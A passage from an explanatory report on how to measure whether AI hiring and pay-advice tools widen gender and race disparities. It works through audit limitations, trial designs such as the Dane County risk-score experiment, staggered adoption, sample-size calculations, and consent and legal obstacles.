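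| Jobs | Model gap | Effect of a recommendation | Effect of the bias on interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of jobs | 10 points | 0 | 0 |
| Other half | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 5 points | 0.5 | 0 |

If recruiters instead followed the model only in the jobs where it was biased, the two averages would be the same, but the bias would give men a 5-point advantage overall. In general,

average of (G × E) = average G × average E + covariance of G and E

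The covariance is positive if recruiters rely on the model most where it is most biased (+2.5 points in this example) and negative if they rely on it least there (−2.5 points).

The covariance is unlikely to be zero. In the laboratory experiments, people seemed to copy the bias in the advice when candidates were nearly tied and to correct it when a score looked wrong. A researcher therefore has to measure G and E in the same jobs, and ideally for the same kind of applicant, rather than take G from an audit of engineering jobs and E from an experiment on choosing housekeepers.

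E can also differ between men and women. Suppose a recommendation raises a man's chance of an interview by 30 points and a woman's by 20. If the model recommends half of each group, it adds 15 points to men's interview rate and 10 points to women's, which gives men a 5-point advantage even though the model recommends both groups at the same rate.

### What the tool replaces

Even with the right G and E, the product only compares a biased model with an unbiased version of the same model. C also depends on how biased the recruiters were before. If adherence, a, is the same for men and women, the earlier formula for a recruiter's gap gives

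C = a × (model gap − recruiters' own gap)

The table applies this to three hypothetical employers. Each adopts a model that favours men by 2 points, and adherence is 0.8. A minus sign in the first two columns means a gap in favour of women.

| Recruiters' gap before | Gap with the tool | Change in disparity |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 2.6 points | −2.4 points |
| None | 1.6 points | +1.6 points |
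| −3 points | 1 point | +4 points |

An audit would find the same bias at all three employers, and multiplying it by adherence would give 1.6 points each time. Yet adopting the tool helps women at the employer with the most biased recruiters and hurts them at the other two. Correcting the model's bias would still reduce the final gap by 1.6 points at every employer, so the benefit at one of them doesn't excuse it.

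The same reasoning applies to pay. Women on Hired.com asked for 2.9% less than men with comparable résumés. If they had all followed a chatbot that told women to ask for 1% less than men, the gap would have shrunk. But the chatbot would have created a gap between men and women who would otherwise have asked for the same salary.

C can also differ from zero when G is zero. When Gaebler and colleagues removed names and pronouns from real teaching applications, the differences in selection rates between groups hardly changed. An audit that swapped names would correctly show that names don't affect such a system's output, but an employer that adopted the system could still interview a different mix of people.

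### Unobserved differences and cut-offs

Economists criticised audits of human employers long before LLMs existed. Some early audits sent pairs of trained testers to apply in person and recorded job offers. Heckman (1998), in *Detecting Discrimination*, reproduces the results of 197 such tests in Chicago. In 86% of them, either both testers or neither got the job. Only the white tester got it in 9.6%, and only the Black tester in 4.5%. Heckman saw this as at most a slight preference for white applicants, and argued that even this might not be discrimination.

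Heckman and Siegelman's argument starts from the fact that a résumé shows only part of what an employer cares about. Suppose the unseen part has the same average in two groups but varies more in one, with a standard deviation of 1.5 instead of 1. The employer wants anyone whose total quality is above a fixed cut-off. If the researcher's résumés are one unit below the cut-off, about 25% of people in the more varied group would be good enough overall, compared with 16% in the other. If the résumés are one unit above it, the figures are 75% and 84%. An employer that applied the same standard to everyone could therefore seem to favour either group, depending on how strong the researcher made the résumés.

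Neumark, in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies*, offers a statistical remedy, which needs résumés of varying quality. In the model behind it,

chance of a callback = Φ[(βX + γ − c) / σ]

where X is the applicant's credentials, β is what they are worth to the employer, γ is the penalty for belonging to the group, c is the cut-off and σ is the spread of the unobserved qualities. Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. If credentials are worth the same in both groups, a better résumé should have a smaller effect inside the brackets for the group with the larger spread. Comparing the two effects gives the ratio of the spreads, and the researcher can then estimate γ without the distortion.

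Neumark and Rich, in *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?*, applied this correction to the ten studies with suitable data. The evidence of discrimination in housing remained. In the labour market, just over half of the estimates fell to near zero, lost statistical significance or changed sign. Some of these changes may reflect lower precision, because the method has to estimate the spreads as well as the penalty. The method also assumes that credentials are worth the same in both groups. Bertrand and Mullainathan found that a stronger résumé helped white-named applicants more, which could mean that employers gave Black applicants less credit for the same experience.

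This objection is easier to answer when testing LLMs than when testing employers. A researcher can ask a model for scores, which involve no cut-off, and can test thousands of résumés at every level of quality. The objection still applies to an audit that collects only yes-or-no answers about similar résumés.

### What a name stands for

Names can also suggest social class. Vohra and Ravikiran accept that their design can't separate the effect of class from that of race, and Born and colleagues note that names may signal race, age or class as well as gender. Using many names helps, and so does stating the characteristic directly, as Born and colleagues did in their first experiment. Which characteristic a model responds to makes little difference to someone it rejects because of a name, but it affects any estimate of the total harm, because a penalty for distinctively Black names might not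 apply to Black applicants whose names don't suggest their race.

A deeper objection is that nobody can change race and nothing else. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that race affects what an applicant's other details mean. Because the United States segregated its schools and neglected those that Black children attended, an employer may read the same high school diploma differently on a Black applicant's résumé than on a white applicant's. Similarly, a man and a woman who apply for a job in identical skirts differ in more than their sex. Kohler-Hausmann still thinks that audits can provide evidence of discrimination, because most people agree that applicants with those credentials deserve equal treatment rather than because the experiment has isolated race.

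Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, replies that these experiments change a signal of race, not race itself. Past discrimination may have affected an applicant's qualifications, and a recruiter may also react to the applicant's race today. Swapping names tests only the recruiter's reaction, and requires no claim about what the applicant's life would have been like as a member of another race. Weinberger agrees that deciding what counts as a signal of race takes social and moral judgement.

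Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) question the common practice of equating the effect of perceived race with "disparate treatment", the legal term for treating people differently because of their race.

Weinberger's reply seems enough to justify using audits to test whether a model reacts to names. A trial of the tool mostly avoids the dispute, because it changes the employer's software and leaves the applicants as they are. People could still disagree about whether the resulting disparity was unfair.

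### Further problems with AI

Audits rarely use the same prompt as employers. Karvonen and Marks showed that adding ordinary company details to a prompt can produce a gap, so even G may be wrong for the system an employer uses.

Models also change quickly. A study that follows new employees' pay for three years will probably describe a model the employer has already replaced, and Born and colleagues limit their conclusions to the versions they tested. Researchers could ask the vendor to keep one version running throughout a trial, or at least record which version was used for each decision. The results would still describe an old model, but E might carry over to a new one better than G if recruiters treat its advice the same way.

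Applicants also compete for the same places. Suppose 100 people apply for 10 interviews, and a researcher shows the recruiter AI reports on a random 50 of them. The reports make those applicants look more impressive, so 7 of them get interviews, compared with 3 of the others. The researcher might conclude that a report raises an applicant's chance from 6% to 14%. But if all 100 had reports, there would still be only 10 interviews and the average chance would still be 10%. Randomising whole vacancies, so that the recruiter sees reports on all the applicants or none, avoids this error. But it doesn't capture effects on other employers, which may hire some of the people the first one rejects.

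### Showing or hiding the advice

The most direct design is to use the tool on every vacancy but show its advice to recruiters on only some of them, chosen at random. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial of this design in a court in Dane County, Wisconsin. A judge decided whether to release people who had been arrested, and on what terms. Staff calculated risk scores for every case, but gave them to the judge only if the case number was even. The judge could ignore the scores.

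In the first 1,891 cases, the scores had little effect overall. The judge released about 75% of people without cash bail when the scores were hidden and 74% when they were shown. But the paper's counts give a different picture by sex:

| Released without cash bail | Women | Men | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores hidden | 79% | 74% | 5 points |
| Scores shown | 84% | 72% | 12 points |

The formula for the scores didn't use sex, so changing only an arrested person's sex would have shown no model gap. Yet the disparity in the judge's decisions seems to have grown by about 6.6 points. This is an estimate of C, but the data include only 400 women, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly −2 to +15 points. Imai and colleagues call the evidence suggestive.

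A similar trial in hiring could record interviews, offers and starting salaries for each group. Because the tool would run on the other vacancies with its recommendations hidden, researchers would know whom it would have recommended there. They could then estimate E separately for men and women.

Recruiters who see the tool's advice on some vacancies may learn its standards and apply them to others where the advice is hidden, which complicates the comparison between the two. Wang and Baiocchi (2026) show in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* that randomising case by case can give a biased estimate if people come to trust the tool more, tire of its alerts or learn when to rely on it. They also reviewed 274 trials of algorithmic assistance, mostly in medicine, and found that only 51 dealt with such changes.

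Wang and Baiocchi separate the effect of using a tool for the first time from the further effect of getting used to it. The two add up to the full effect of having the tool throughout. If a tool widens the gap between men and women by 1 point when recruiters first use it, and by another 2 points once they trust it, a one-day trial would find only a third of the full effect. Wang and Baiocchi also define the effect of taking the tool away after repeated use, which in hiring could show whether recruiters keep a bias they have picked up from it.

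To estimate all of these, they propose giving some decision-makers the tool throughout the trial, never giving it to others, and having the rest start or stop using it at different times. Their method assumes that the tool gives a single recommendation and stays the same during the trial, so it would suit a fixed screening model better than a chatbot that its developer keeps updating.

### Designs without a new experiment

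A score cut-off can create something close to a random experiment. At pymetrics, applicants who scored just above 0.5 got a "recommend" and those just below did not, although the two groups played the games almost equally well. Suppose, using invented rates, that 6% of applicants just above the cut-off got the job and 2% of those just below did. The recommendation then probably raised the chance of being hired by 4 percentage points. A larger increase for men than for women would mean that employers gave a recommendation more weight when the applicant was a man.

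This comparison only works if nothing else changes at the cut-off and the employer can't see the exact score. It estimates E for borderline applicants but gives no direct estimate of C, because the tool has scored every applicant. Bommasani and colleagues had the scores but not the employers' decisions, so they couldn't make this comparison.

Researchers can estimate C when a company adopts a tool in stages. Suppose a company introduces a screening tool at 20 of its 40 offices in January and at the rest a year later. Over that year, the gap between men's and women's interview rates falls from 5 points to 4 at the offices with the tool, and from 5 to 4.5 at the others. The tool's estimated effect is −0.5 points (−1 minus −0.5). But if managers chose the order, they might have started with the offices where staff cared most about equality, and the gap there might have narrowed more even without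 the tool. Drawing lots for the order would solve this problem and cost the company little.

For salary advice, researchers could link payroll or tax records to chat logs, which show what each person asked and what the chatbot suggested. Simply comparing the pay of people who got higher and lower suggestions would be misleading, because those who got lower ones may describe less experience or work in cheaper cities. A chatbot company could instead choose users at random and remove names and other signs of gender from their salary questions before the model answers. Other users would get the usual answers, so the experiment wouldn't deliberately give anyone worse advice than usual. If women in the first group later earned more than women who got the usual answers, the usual advice was probably lowering women's pay.

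### How many people a study needs

Suppose an employer calls back 10% of one group and 9% of another. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, a study needs this many applicants in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.10 × 0.90 + 0.09 × 0.91] / (0.10 − 0.09)² ≈ 13,500

By the same formula, a study needs only about 1,100 applicants per group to detect the 3.2-point gap that Bertrand and Mullainathan found. Studies of rarer outcomes need more applicants. If 2% of one group and 1.8% of the other get job offers, a relative difference of 10%, the study needs about 73,000 per group.

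Estimating C requires even more applicants because it compares two gaps. At callback rates of around 10%, detecting a change of 1 percentage point in the disparity takes about 108,000 applicants, made up of 27,000 men and 27,000 women with the tool and as many without it. Most employers don't get that many, but about 45 average positions at pymetrics do. Randomising whole vacancies could require still more applicants, since a tool's effect may vary from job to job.

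Studies of pay could be smaller if the effect is large enough. If salaries vary by about 20% between people in similar jobs, detecting a 1% difference in pay between women who get the usual advice and women who get gender-blind advice would take about 6,300 women in each group. If only half of the difference in advice carried through to their pay, the effect would be 0.5%, and detecting it would take about 25,000 in each group. So many people ask ChatGPT about pay that the number of users would not limit such a study.

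### Access, consent and law

Bommasani and colleagues had access to the pymetrics records only until the end of 2025, under agreements to keep company information confidential. They worry that their findings will discourage other vendors from sharing data voluntarily.

Consent is difficult because telling people about a trial can change what they do. Recruiters who know that researchers are watching for bias may choose more carefully. Ethics boards can approve such trials, as Harvard's did for the Dane County experiment, but a private company testing its own software may not need approval. Chat logs about pay often include personal details. Linking them to someone's salary would normally require that person's permission, and those who agree may not be typical users.

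The law can also discourage a trial, because rejected applicants could use an unfavourable result in court even if the employer assigned the tool to vacancies without regard to anyone's race or sex. If early results showed that the tool widened a disparity, the employer would have to decide whether to keep using it until the trial ended. Stopping early would protect later applicants but make the estimate less certain.

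Bommasani and colleagues suggest that lawmakers consider requiring access for independent researchers, as the EU's Digital Services Act does for very large online platforms. Researchers with linked records of recommendations, decisions and pay could study cut-offs and staggered adoption. A randomised trial would still need an employer or vendor willing to withhold the tool from some vacancies.
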